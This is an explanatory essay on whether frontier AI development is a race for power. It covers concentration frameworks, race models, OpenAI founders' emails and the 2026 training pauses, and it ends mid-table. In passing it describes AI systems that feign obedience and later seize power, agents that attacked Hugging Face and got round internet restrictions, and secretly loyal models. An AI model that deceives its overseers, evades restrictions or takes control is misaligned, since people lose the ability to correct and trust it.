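# Is AI development a race for power, and will it end in a power grab?

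## What is being claimed about AI and power?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that once required human intelligence, such as writing, programming, planning and research. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build today's most capable general models, called frontier AI. Building them takes a great deal of compute, meaning the specialised chips and processing used to train and run models. People make two claims about power in this industry, often together.

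The motive claim is that competition for economic or political power mainly drives AI development. The outcome claim is that this development will end with a very small group in control. Either claim can be true while the other is false, as four invented cases show. It is easy to infer the outcome claim from the motive claim, though, by assuming that people who build a powerful tool because they want power will use it to take power.

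AI could leave a few people in control even if none of them set out to gain it. Suppose that several AI firms want profit but not economic power, and would settle for a good margin in a crowded market rather than try to dictate terms to it. Customers keep choosing the cheapest and best supplier until one firm runs the payments, logistics and public records of forty countries, and no government can risk defying it. Or suppose that a laboratory builds a dangerous system because it fears that a careless rival will build it first, and its five directors then decide that they can trust nobody else with it.

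People who develop AI to gain power may not get it. Two governments might each fund AI in the hope of dominating the other, but reach the same level within weeks, so that neither can dictate anything. A company head might want to rule his country, but rivals could copy his models within months, a court could block his largest merger, and his best engineers could resign. Motives still matter somewhat, because a person who wants control will take an opportunity that others would leave alone, but we can't infer from motives that one will arise.

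### Power, concentration and seizure

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, July 2026) defines power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist, a definition adapted from the sociologist Max Weber. In *Who Rules America?*, Domhoff treats Weber's definition as an account of distributive power, which concerns who has power over whom, and distinguishes it from collective power, a group's capacity to grow and produce. AI could raise a society's collective power while concentrating distributive power in fewer hands, so that people grow richer but lose their say.

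Power is hard to measure. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl argued that any definition that captures the ordinary meaning of the word will be hard to apply in concrete research, and concluded that researchers would need workable substitutes. Shares of income, chips or votes are such substitutes, and each can mislead.

Power concentration is a shift of power from many actors to few, by any route, intended or not. A power grab is a deliberate and illegitimate seizure of power over a state or another institution, such as a company. A president who cancels the next election has grabbed power, but a party that gains power by winning an election with the help of AI-written leaflets has not. Many real cases fall in between. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar calls the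 line between democratic backsliding and a coup by a sitting head of state blurry and political. Entrenchment means that nobody can effectively challenge or remove those who hold power. A ruler can become entrenched without a coup, and many coup leaders never do.

Language models refuse requests to take power from others more often than requests to gain it at nobody's expense. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models with 576 English requests for help. The models refused 3.1% of requests in which the user would gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5% of those in which someone else would lose power without the user gaining any, and 23.6% of those in which the user would take power from another party. In this last group, refusals rose from 13.8% when the target was an individual to 41.3% when it was a whole society, so the models gave at least some help with more than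 half of the society-wide requests. This may be less serious than it sounds, because the requests named no method and the researchers counted partial help as help. Their category of power grabbing is also much broader than the one used here, since it includes rivalry at work and in markets and has no test of legitimacy.

### What an extreme case requires

Stead and Hobbs use the word "extreme" only for scenarios that meet three conditions. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire great power. They must use that power to severely disempower most people. And the disempowerment must become entrenched in the structure of society, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

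An actor can gain power through better models. A lead in models can build up over years, open suddenly, or pass instantly to someone who hacks or commandeers the systems. Power can also come from controlling hardware. By Stead and Hobbs's figures, Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026; TSMC of Taiwan makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of global AI compute capacity. Even equal access to AI can produce unequal gains, since a government with a large security service can do more with surveillance software than a citizen can do with a chatbot.

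Disempowerment may be political, economic, military or epistemic, the last meaning that someone else controls what people can know and believe. On entrenchment, Stead and Hobbs look at what has removed rulers in the past and ask whether AI would weaken it. Generals and ministers can turn on a leader and workers can strike, but they lose that leverage if AI can replace them. Foreign rivals can catch up unless the leader's advantage is self-reinforcing. Every dictator eventually dies, but the values a dictator has had built into AI systems may outlast him. A society may also come to depend on those systems too much to risk switching them off.

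In one invented case that would meet every condition, a head of state controls the only AI systems that can do AI research without human help. Over four years she replaces the officer corps, the police and the tax service with software that her office controls. Elections continue, but the ministries ignore the winners. Her new weapons neutralise other countries' nuclear deterrents, and those countries accept her terms. Most people in the world have now lost their say in how they are governed, and no strike, mutiny, vote or foreign army can remove her.

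By contrast, a company might use AI to design drugs two years ahead of everyone else, earn more than any firm in history, and usually get its way when it lobbies. It would have acquired power through AI. But if its customers are healthier and no less free, parliament taxes its profits, courts enforce competition law against it, and its rivals catch up in the third year, then only the condition of acquisition holds.

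The framework gives no threshold for "severely", and the word "majority" creates a problem of scale. Because Stead and Hobbs have global disempowerment in mind, a coup in a country of ten million people could be total and permanent for its inhabitants and still fall short of an extreme case. Requiring separate conditions is still useful, because concentration of power alone does not establish permanent disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could cause catastrophe, makes the same point, arguing that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain how influence turns harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

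### How widely power is spread today, and what could change that

Any forecast of how concentrated power will become needs a starting point, and Hadshar's 2025 profile for 80,000 Hours gives figures for the present. Over 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, the three richest men are worth around $1 trillion between them, and almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. But the gap between the world's high and low incomes is narrowing, more than two billion people live in electoral democracies, the largest national economy accounts for only about a quarter of world output, and no company's revenue equals even 1% of it. Walmart, the company with the largest revenue, took in $680 billion against a world GDP of $110 trillion, or about 0.6%. These figures show that the world is far from rule by a handful of people, but they measure income and voting rights.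 Dahl's problem therefore applies to them, because a firm with a tiny share of world revenue could still have great power over one thing that everybody needs.

Hadshar describes three dynamics that could concentrate power. The first is a power grab, in which people use AI to seize control of existing institutions. The second is economic. Some actors could become so rich that they can sway those institutions or ignore them, and in the extreme case one country or company might outgrow the rest of the world combined. The third, which she calls epistemic interference, is the erosion of people's ability to understand events and coordinate in their own interest. Some of this would be deliberate, as with propaganda or AI advisers that quietly favour the company that made them, and some would result from change too fast for anyone to keep up with.

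She worries most about combinations of the three. Wealth buys the political influence that makes a power grab possible, a successful grab brings control over wealth and information, and a confused public resists neither. She admits that the epistemic part is the least studied, and that experts disagree about which of the three matters most. She told 80,000 Hours in an interview that if AI never advanced beyond its level at the time, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, within the historical range. Her case for unprecedented concentration depends on AI that can do most or all human work.

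### The outcome claim as a chain

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, contains a strong version of the outcome claim. On its account the need for compute has already left five companies in control of the general models on which other software runs, their advantages in data and compute reinforce themselves, and the resulting concentration will be nearly impossible to reverse. An oligopoly, however, is a fact about a market. Several things have to happen between a market with five sellers and a society with a handful of rulers:

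1. Frontier AI costs so much that only a few developers can build it.
2. One of them gains a lasting lead.
3. AI replaces the people whose cooperation rulers need.
4. Someone uses this position to take control.
5. The control becomes entrenched.

High costs keep rivals out only if there is no cheaper way to enter the market. One possibility is to use an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run it.

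Whether a lead lasts depends on the catch-up lag, the time a follower needs to match what the leader can do today. Those who expect a long lag usually expect an intelligence explosion, the very fast progress that would follow if AI systems did the research that improves AI systems. As Hadshar points out, followers could have explosions too, so the leader stays ahead only if the followers start far enough behind or its own first burst is large enough. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the possibility that even a temporary lead could let a country or company at the frontier gain permanent dominance, by seizing sources of power that nobody has yet exploited.

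Much of the argument depends on AI replacing people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Anyone who wants to run something that large, including a country, has to persuade a great many people that it is at least tolerable. If AI could do the work instead, a small group could attempt what most people would refuse to join. One example is an AI-enabled coup, a power grab over a state in which AI does work that once needed many human supporters. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) identifies three openings for one: an AI workforce openly built to obey a single leader (singular loyalty), AI that serves someone without its users' knowledge (secret loyalty), and a few people having sole use of the most capable systems (exclusive access).

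If each of the five links in this chain had a 70% chance of holding, given the links before it, the whole chain would have about a 17% chance. For the whole chain to be 90% likely, each link would have to be about 98% likely. These figures are only illustrative, but claiming that the outcome "will" happen takes much more confidence than claiming that it "could", which is why Hadshar and Stead and Hobbs write "could". The links also tend to hold or fail together, since an intelligence explosion would both lengthen the lead and speed up the replacement of workers. The outcome could also come about in other ways, so its total probability is higher than the chain's.

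A slow concentration of power depends on fewer conditions. It can happen without anyone taking control by force or fraud, and without one developer staying in the lead. If AI takes over most paid work, income moves from workers to the owners of capital even when ten developers compete to sell the AI. A government that draws most of its revenue from AI companies then has less reason to please its voters. It doesn't even require that there be few developers, because the gains could go to those who own the chips or the businesses that use the AI. But it does require AI to replace people, because most people keep their leverage as long as strikes, tax revolts and desertion still hurt those in power. The concentration must also become entrenched if the claim is about how things end rather than about a few bad decades.

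Hadshar's own illustration for 80,000 Hours has a leading company but no seizure of power. A fictional company, Apex AI, automates its research in 2029 and obtains three of the nine seats on a government council that oversees all American AI development. Its systems come to draft most of the council's proposals, evaluate the options, and filter the information that reaches the other members. By 2035 its executives could take over the council outright but have no need to.

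### Obedient AI and AI that takes power for itself

The outcome claim is about people seizing power. A related worry is AI takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals of their own and gain control at the expense of everyone, including the people who built them. This would be a failure of alignment, the work of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals that its makers or users intend. In a human power grab, the AI does what someone wants and so helps that person take control.

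Better alignment therefore makes a takeover by AI less likely, but it may make a human power grab more likely by giving a would-be ruler a workforce that never hesitates. Visible failures of alignment can deter a coup, because a plotter who suspects that the AI might turn on him has reason to hold back. A failure that nobody notices would not deter him. Forethought describes a coup that succeeds with AI systems that only appear obedient and later seize power from the person who used them.

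That case is a human power grab followed by an AI takeover, and Hadshar doubts that there is a clean line between the two. Many scenarios contain some of both, and she does not think either is obviously much worse. Some precautions also guard against both. For example, auditing a model for hidden goals makes it harder for either an executive or an AI system to tamper with it.

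## Are AI developers racing for power, for profit or out of fear?

It is hard to tell whether AI developers want power, because competition can make people act as though they do when they don't. Suppose that the founders of a laboratory care only about curing diseases. Frontier models need more compute every year, and to pay for it the founders need investors, who prefer companies that look likely to win a market. Founders who refuse to chase market share run out of money, so after a few years only those who chased it are still building frontier models. An outsider would see an industry full of firms trying to dominate, whatever their founders had wanted.

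The early history of OpenAI, which began as a non-profit in 2015, partly fits this pattern. In a July 2017 email published by OpenAI (2024), co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially each year. Elon Musk, another co-founder, wrote in December 2018 that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year immediately or should give up. Three months later, OpenAI announced a for-profit arm. The need for money explains why the founders of a charity sought investors, but not why they quarrelled in 2017 over who would control a for-profit company.

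### Four explanations and what each predicts

Writers who explain the AI industry in terms of power criticise it on different grounds. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argues in *Artificial Power* (2025) that the public should ask whether the unaccountable power of companies such as OpenAI is good for society, rather than whether their chatbots are useful. In *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao compares the leading AI companies to colonial empires, which took other people's resources and labour and justified it with a promise of progress. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the public's consent while claiming to respect democracy.

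These charges mostly concern what the companies do to other people and whether anyone agreed to it. They could all be true of a company whose staff wanted only a good salary.

The journalist Garrison Lovely, in Obsolete, comes closer to a claim about motive. His main example is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021 and which now competes with OpenAI. Lovely argues that Amodei chose to build a technology he believed could cause human extinction, and has gained billions of dollars and a nation state's influence by doing so. He also argues that Amodei treats democratic control as something to arrange over several years, although Amodei thinks extremely powerful AI could arrive next year. When CBS asked Amodei whether he would give the technology up to the government, he favoured joint oversight by several democracies but was unsure about handing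 it over. Lovely concludes that Amodei would never fully subordinate himself to any government or group of governments. That is a lot to infer from an interview, and Amodei gave a reason for his hesitation that is unrelated to ambition. He said a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could.

If developers mainly want power, we would expect them to give up money to keep control. They would resist any arrangement that lets outsiders remove them, even if resisting drove investors away.

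An owner motivated by ordinary profit will give up power for money. They will sell control at a high enough price, and will drop a line of research that stops making money, however much influence it brings.

If developers are racing out of fear that someone worse will build advanced AI first, they should watch particular rivals closely, speeding up when a feared rival makes progress and slowing down if they can verify that it has slowed. They might even merge with a competitor they trust, which someone who wanted to be in charge would not do.

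Some people may also build AI because they are curious or convinced that it will do great good, and they would do so even without rivals and for modest pay. Amodei told Big Technology for its profile *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) that the dot-com boom of his school years did not interest him because he wanted to discover fundamental scientific truth. But the same profile reports that he hopes Anthropic's size will help him influence the industry's direction. People who are convinced that AI will do great good can have a reason to seek power as a means to that end. The claim that AI developers are motivated by power is much easier to defend if it includes them as well as people who want power for its own sake.

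Competition by itself predicts something else again, that replacing the people in charge would change little.

### How far competition alone can go

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI, but no team wants to dominate anyone. Each team has a level of capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

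A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In a simple example, two teams have an enmity of 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Capability ranges from 0 to 1, so the largest possible difference in skill counts for as much as dropping every precaution. Both teams start at total safety, and one considers cutting its safety by one percentage point. The cut raises its chance of winning by one percentage point. Winning is worth 1 to the team and losing is worth nothing, so its expected gain is 0.01. The cut also adds a one-point chance of disaster if the team wins. It wins half the time, so this risk reduces the gain by 0.005. The team is still better off cutting safety, and the other team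 has the same incentive.

As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable, because the winner's AI is more likely to fail. When *s* reaches 0.5, a further one-point cut would add 0.005 to a team's chance of building a successful AI by making it more likely to win, and subtract 0.005 by making its AI more likely to fail, so both teams stop cutting. The chance of disaster is now 50%. Each team has a 25% chance of building a successful AI, compared with 50% if both had stayed at total safety. Neither could have avoided this loss by being more careful alone.

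With *n* teams, and capability ranging from 0 to some maximum *µ*, the same reasoning gives *s* = *µ*/(*en*) whenever that is less than 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. Putting *µ* = 1 into Armstrong and colleagues' formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
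| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Knowledge raises the risk because a team that knows it is only just behind has a reason to gamble, which forces the leader to gamble too. A leader whose margin is at least *e* takes no risks.

The model doesn't distinguish between reasons for enmity (*e*). A firm may fear a rival's success because coming second would bankrupt it, because it thinks the rival is careless, or because its founder wants to rule. If *e* is the same, the firm neglects safety to the same degree in each case, so an observer can't infer much from a reckless race about whether the racers want power.

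*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model by letting competitors promise in advance to donate part of the winner's profits to good causes. If they promise half, and value the donations as highly as their own profits, an enmity of 1 has the same effect as an enmity of 0.5. For two teams that know nothing of each other's capability, the risk then falls from 50% to zero. It falls because losing is less bad for each team, even though the teams are as greedy and frightened as before.

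Armstrong and colleagues assume a single winner and a single choice of safety level, but real AI companies sell competing products for years and keep adjusting their pace. More recent models account for this. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into impatience, the harm that a company's risks impose on others, and the contest for the prize. Only the contest requires a rival, so a developer that doesn't care about coming first may still go too fast because it is impatient or ignores the harm to others.

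### What OpenAI's founders wrote to one another

The fullest private record of motives in the industry comes from the dispute between Musk and OpenAI, and it starts with a fear of Google. In May 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that someone other than Google should do it first. A month later he proposed a laboratory that would use AI to empower individuals. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and five people, including Altman and Musk, would decide what that meant when it was unclear.

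As the fear explanation predicts, Musk was afraid of a particular rival, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes him writing in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

By September 2017, OpenAI's founders were negotiating over a for-profit company. According to OpenAI's published timeline, Musk demanded majority equity, "absolute control" and the job of chief executive. The timeline quotes him as saying he would "unequivocally have initial control". The full email, which OpenAI printed further down, continues "but this will change quickly". In it, Musk described a board that would grow to about sixteen people, on which he would have 25% of the influence.

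On 20 September Sutskever and Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work. The two men reminded him that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that he feared one under Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. They wrote that it was a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI unless Sutskever and Brockman committed to staying.

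The same email contains evidence of other motives. The senders admitted that they had let the prospect of financial returns within two or three years drive their decisions, and that they had not pressed the question of control because they thought their own equity was good enough. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, whether AGI was truly his primary motivation, and how it connected to his political goals. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* highlighted these questions about Altman and noted that he did become chief executive. When a board dismissed him in 2023, he returned within days and the board was replaced.

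Brockman is more candid about money in his private notes. In September 2017 he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" According to Fortune (2026), he added that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics", a concern about control as well as wealth. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman’s deposition* (2026) reports that he described becoming a billionaire as a secondary motivation that "definitely mattered" to him.

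That November he wrote that he and Sutskever wanted a for-profit company, that "the true answer is that we want him out", and that it would be "morally bankrupt" to take the non-profit from Musk and convert it without him. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) replies that the two men were reluctant to make a promise they might break, and never made it. It also prints their ranking of the options, which put a for-profit with "appropriate control structure" first, a well-funded non-profit second, and leaving to start something of their own third. People who wanted only money would have had little reason to rank a non-profit above a new company.

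The trial added evidence but didn't settle any of this. The exhibits included texts in which Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, discussed buying OpenAI together, according to Gold and Delouya's *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (2026). On 18 May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its finding. The jury therefore never considered whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity's mission, as Tom's Hardware notes in *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that Musk told his followers he had lost on a "calendar technicality" and would appeal.

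The emails count against the view that talk of tyranny is only public relations, since the founders were using the argument in private seven years before OpenAI published it. But Sutskever and Brockman also stood to gain from the argument, because denying Musk control would leave more of it for them and Altman.

### What leaders say now

In February 2026, Amodei told a podcast that he was at least somewhat uncomfortable with how much power a few companies had gained "almost overnight, almost by accident", and that there was some randomness in who ended up leading them, Gupta reported for Mint. This account excuses Amodei himself, among others. If he is right, power is a by-product of fast growth, and the claim that developers are racing for it is mostly wrong.

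Altman worries that other people's fear of AI could concentrate power. *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026) reports an August interview in which he warned that people who feel a need to protect the world from AI may ask everyone to trade liberty for safety, leaving control with a few. Altman named nobody, but Wheatley infers that he meant Amodei, who has called for more regulation than Altman wants.

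The quarrel became more personal in November, when Axios reported that rival executives were pushing back against a view it described as common inside Anthropic, that people should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Axios cited an old slide, made public in litigation, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Lovely gives the fuller wording and attributes it to the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. The question on the slide was "What is our vision for a better world" in five, ten or fifteen years, with the phrase about a god in brackets. The phrase could have been a goal, a joke or a prompt for discussion.

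Amodei replied on 26 November that it was absurd to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. In his post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes at length, he wrote that the case against autocracy applies word for word to government by AI, and that he had already strongly opposed AI laboratories usurping power. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* also reports his prediction in late 2024 that AI systems would be leaders and would order humans around. The two statements are compatible, because he could predict this without wanting it. His denial came a week after Anthropic's stock-market debut, when both he and his rivals had commercial reasons to care how the company looked.

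Statements that go against the speaker's interests are better evidence. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added, "This is not a marketing stunt" (quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026), and said that many executives sound calmer in the press than in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed at the company, agreed with him.

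A year earlier the White House adviser David Sacks had accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of spreading fear to get regulation that would favour his company. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought that Clark and Amodei were sincere, and Coxon's resignation supports him. But fear of AI, unlike fear of a worse competitor, is a reason to leave Anthropic, and people who share it and stay need a further reason to keep building. Amodei and six colleagues said they left OpenAI because they wanted a different approach to developing safer AI, according to CBS News' *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends so much time warning*. The AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, whom Albergotti quotes, accepts that Anthropic's staff are sincere but thinks the company does harm, because its existence makes it seem acceptable for anybody to build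 AI.

Sharma and Monalisa, in a column for the Indian Express, draw a different lesson from Coxon's account. Each company can believe it is acting responsibly and can't slow down because a competitor won't, while the race as a whole remains irresponsible. Armstrong and colleagues' two teams end up in a similar position.

### The pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, two leading AI developers paused some of their work, which is not what we would expect if they simply wanted to win. OpenAI found in July that its AI agents had probably carried out an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, Axios reported, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September,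 after another agent had got round restrictions on internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model planned for October.

On a charitable reading, fear of disaster explains this. Pausing training for weeks is expensive, and an unreleased model earns nothing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that it seems absurd to race forward no matter the consequences once one takes in the stakes. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who increasingly believe they cannot safely slow down alone and want governments or rivals to impose restraint on everyone. This is also why Amodei has called for pacing, the deliberate slowing of frontier AI so that safety work can keep up.

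A cynic would point out that the pauses followed embarrassing incidents and came as both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation that could approach $2 trillion and OpenAI for one of more than $1 trillion. Investors may well forgive a short delay more easily than another break-in. The August pause was also brief. According to Fortune, on August 28 OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, the most capable model it had released.

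Neither reading is well supported, because a developer with any of the four motives would pause if its systems stopped obeying it. A company can't sell an agent that attacks customers, and a would-be ruler needs obedient AI more than anyone. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) makes a similar point with a mathematical model of two firms that can develop AI at any speed from zero to the maximum. Both face a risk of catastrophe when capability runs ahead of safety. When the firms are level with each other, both pause as long as their AI is not too far beyond what safety work can handle, and both race once it is. They do this out of self-interest alone, so the same firm can pause one year and race the next without any change in what it wants.

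The pauses in August and September followed failures, so they show mainly that the companies wanted working systems and didn't want another scandal. They do rule out the crudest claim about motive, that developers accept any risk to stay ahead. A pause would be stronger evidence of motive if a developer took it before any incident and kept to it despite losing ground to a rival as a result.

### Are the United States and China in one race?

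The White House called its AI Action Plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. Critics of regulation argue that any move to slow American companies risks giving China an advantage, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026). Companies use the idea of a race too. In 2017 Musk forwarded his co-founders a news report about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and suggested that it might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and replied that OpenAI should become partly for-profit in 2018 and eventually a government project. In its 2024 post about Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI wrote that it is critical for the United States to remain the global leader in AI, although both sides of the dispute were American.

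Two countries are racing each other only if both are trying to reach the same goal first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence of a determined Chinese push to build superintelligence before the United States does. The Chinese plan that Musk forwarded did aim at world leadership, but for the sake of farming and manufacturing as well as security and surveillance. The "AI Plus" policy that China's State Council issued in August 2025 sets targets for how widely people and businesses use AI.

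The behavior of Chinese companies also fits poorly with a race for sole control. Wheatley notes that virtually all the major ones release open-weight models, which Americans can run too. However, a company that is behind might release its models to undercut the leader's prices, and the Chinese government could have aims that its published plans leave out. The evidence supports a rivalry over industry, security and prestige much more than a race for a decisive lead in superintelligence, although that kind of race would justify taking the greatest risks.

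Believing in a race can help to start one. Ó hÉigeartaigh and the philosopher Stephen Cave warned in 2018 that race rhetoric could be dangerous whether or not a race was under way. Because of this warning, Bova and colleagues wrote "competition" instead of "race" in most of their paper. Supporters of racing treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that one side's decision to race makes the other more likely to follow, that racing brings its own risks, and that its supporters may overestimate the prize. If so, racing may not be in either country's interest.

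Whether a developer gains by racing depends partly on how dangerous racing is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a game in which two careful developers score 59 points each. A developer who cuts corners against a careful rival scores 121.6 points if it escapes disaster, and the rival scores 5.4. If each must make a single, permanent choice, both will cut corners when the chance that doing so ends in disaster is below about 51%, and both will be careful when it is above about 92%. In between, each does best by matching the other, so the result depends on what each expects its rival to do. These percentages depend on invented scores, so they can't be applied to real governments. But if the real situation resembles the middle range, officials in Washington who wrongly fear that Beijing is racing could start a race themselves.

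*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could also come to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, such a strong aversion to losing is a high level of enmity, which officials could feel without wanting to rule anyone.

### What this evidence can't settle

The private record covers very few people. Lawyers for two hostile parties chose most of what the public has seen. Nearly all of it concerns one company, and much of it dates from 2017. The public knows far less about what the leaders of Google DeepMind or the Chinese laboratories write to one another, so Brockman's diary may be a poor guide to the industry as a whole.

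Even a complete record might not show whether a developer acted out of fear or a desire for power. Someone who believes that every rival is reckless has a good reason to want control, and will hire, raise money and lobby much as an ambitious person would. Musk feared a dictatorship under Hassabis, and within about a year his co-founders feared one under Musk. Their behavior would differ if a trustworthy alternative came along, because a frightened person would hand over control and an ambitious one would find a reason not to. No leading developer has yet faced that choice in a form that outsiders could check.

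Showing that a motive was present is also much easier than showing that it is the main reason for AI development. Brockman wanted to be a billionaire, but Google would have kept building AI if he hadn't. To find out how much a motive matters, researchers would need a case in which it disappeared while the others stayed, such as a developer that kept its funding and its rivals but lost any chance of controlling what it built.

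## Does the cost of frontier AI shut out rivals?

A developer will gain little power from an AI system that anyone else can build. The argument that today's AI market will lead to rule by a few people therefore starts from the premise that frontier AI costs too much for all but a few developers.

An AI model costs a lot to develop, but each additional answer costs very little to produce. Suppose a company spends $10 billion developing a model and one cent producing each answer. If it sells a trillion answers, it can cover its costs by charging two cents for each. A rival that spends as much on development but sells half as many answers has to charge three cents. The larger company can undercut the rival, win some of its customers, and then afford to cut prices again.

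### What a developer pays for

The best evidence on costs comes from Anthropic, which published its accounts in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. According to *Anthropic's IPO filings* (Reuters), the company spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses. The remaining $5.3 billion covered staff, marketing and everything else.

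Anthropic's compute bill was $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* gives a breakdown, some of it estimated. Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion, and free use of Anthropic's model, Claude, took at most $640 million. Training, research and the company's own use took at least $5.93 billion, so about two-thirds of the bill did not depend on how many customers Anthropic had. Over the previous year, revenue had grown 14-fold and the cost of serving customers only 2.3-fold. After that cost, Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue, up from 12 cents a year earlier. After marketing and resellers' fees as well, it kept 66 cents.

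AI developers spend most of their research money on experiments. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, finds that the final training run, which produces the released model, accounts for a small fraction of spending on research compute. Epoch's central estimate for MiniMax, a Chinese developer, is about 12%, excluding its Hailuo models. A headline figure of only a few million dollars to train a model may therefore exclude most of what the developer spent learning how to train it.

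Chips cost far more than power in an AI data centre. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, cites an Epoch AI estimate that servers make up 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data centre. Electricity is the largest running cost but a small share of the total. Even a well-funded entrant may be unable to get electricity, however, because a new power plant in the United States typically waits about five years to connect to the grid.

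Developers also have to commit money long before they earn it. By the time it went public, Anthropic had committed about $895 billion to future computing capacity, with about $70 billion due within a year, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). Its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft require minimum payments even if it doesn't use the capacity. These commitments could ruin Anthropic if demand falls short, but they should also worry potential competitors, because a company that must pay for its chips anyway will cut prices before it gives up customers.

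### How many developers can the market support?

A simple model shows how fixed costs limit the number of firms. Suppose customers spend a total of *S* on frontier AI each year, whatever the price. Each of *n* identical firms decides how much to sell, and each unit costs *c* to serve. The price settles where customers' spending buys everything on offer.

A firm that sells *q* units out of a total of *Q* takes in *Sq*/*Q*. Selling one more unit raises its revenue by about *S*(*Q* − *q*)/*Q*². This is less than the price because the extra unit lowers the price of all the others it sells. The firm expands until this extra revenue equals *c*. When all *n* firms are the same size, *Q* = *nq*, and each firm spends *S*(*n* − 1)/*n*² on serving customers. Its revenue is *S*/*n*, so it has *S*/*n*² left.

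That remainder has to cover *F*, the fixed cost of staying at the frontier for a year. Firms can keep entering as long as *S*/*n*² is at least *F*, so the market supports about √(*S*/*F*) of them. If customers spend $200 billion, an invented figure, the remainders are as follows:

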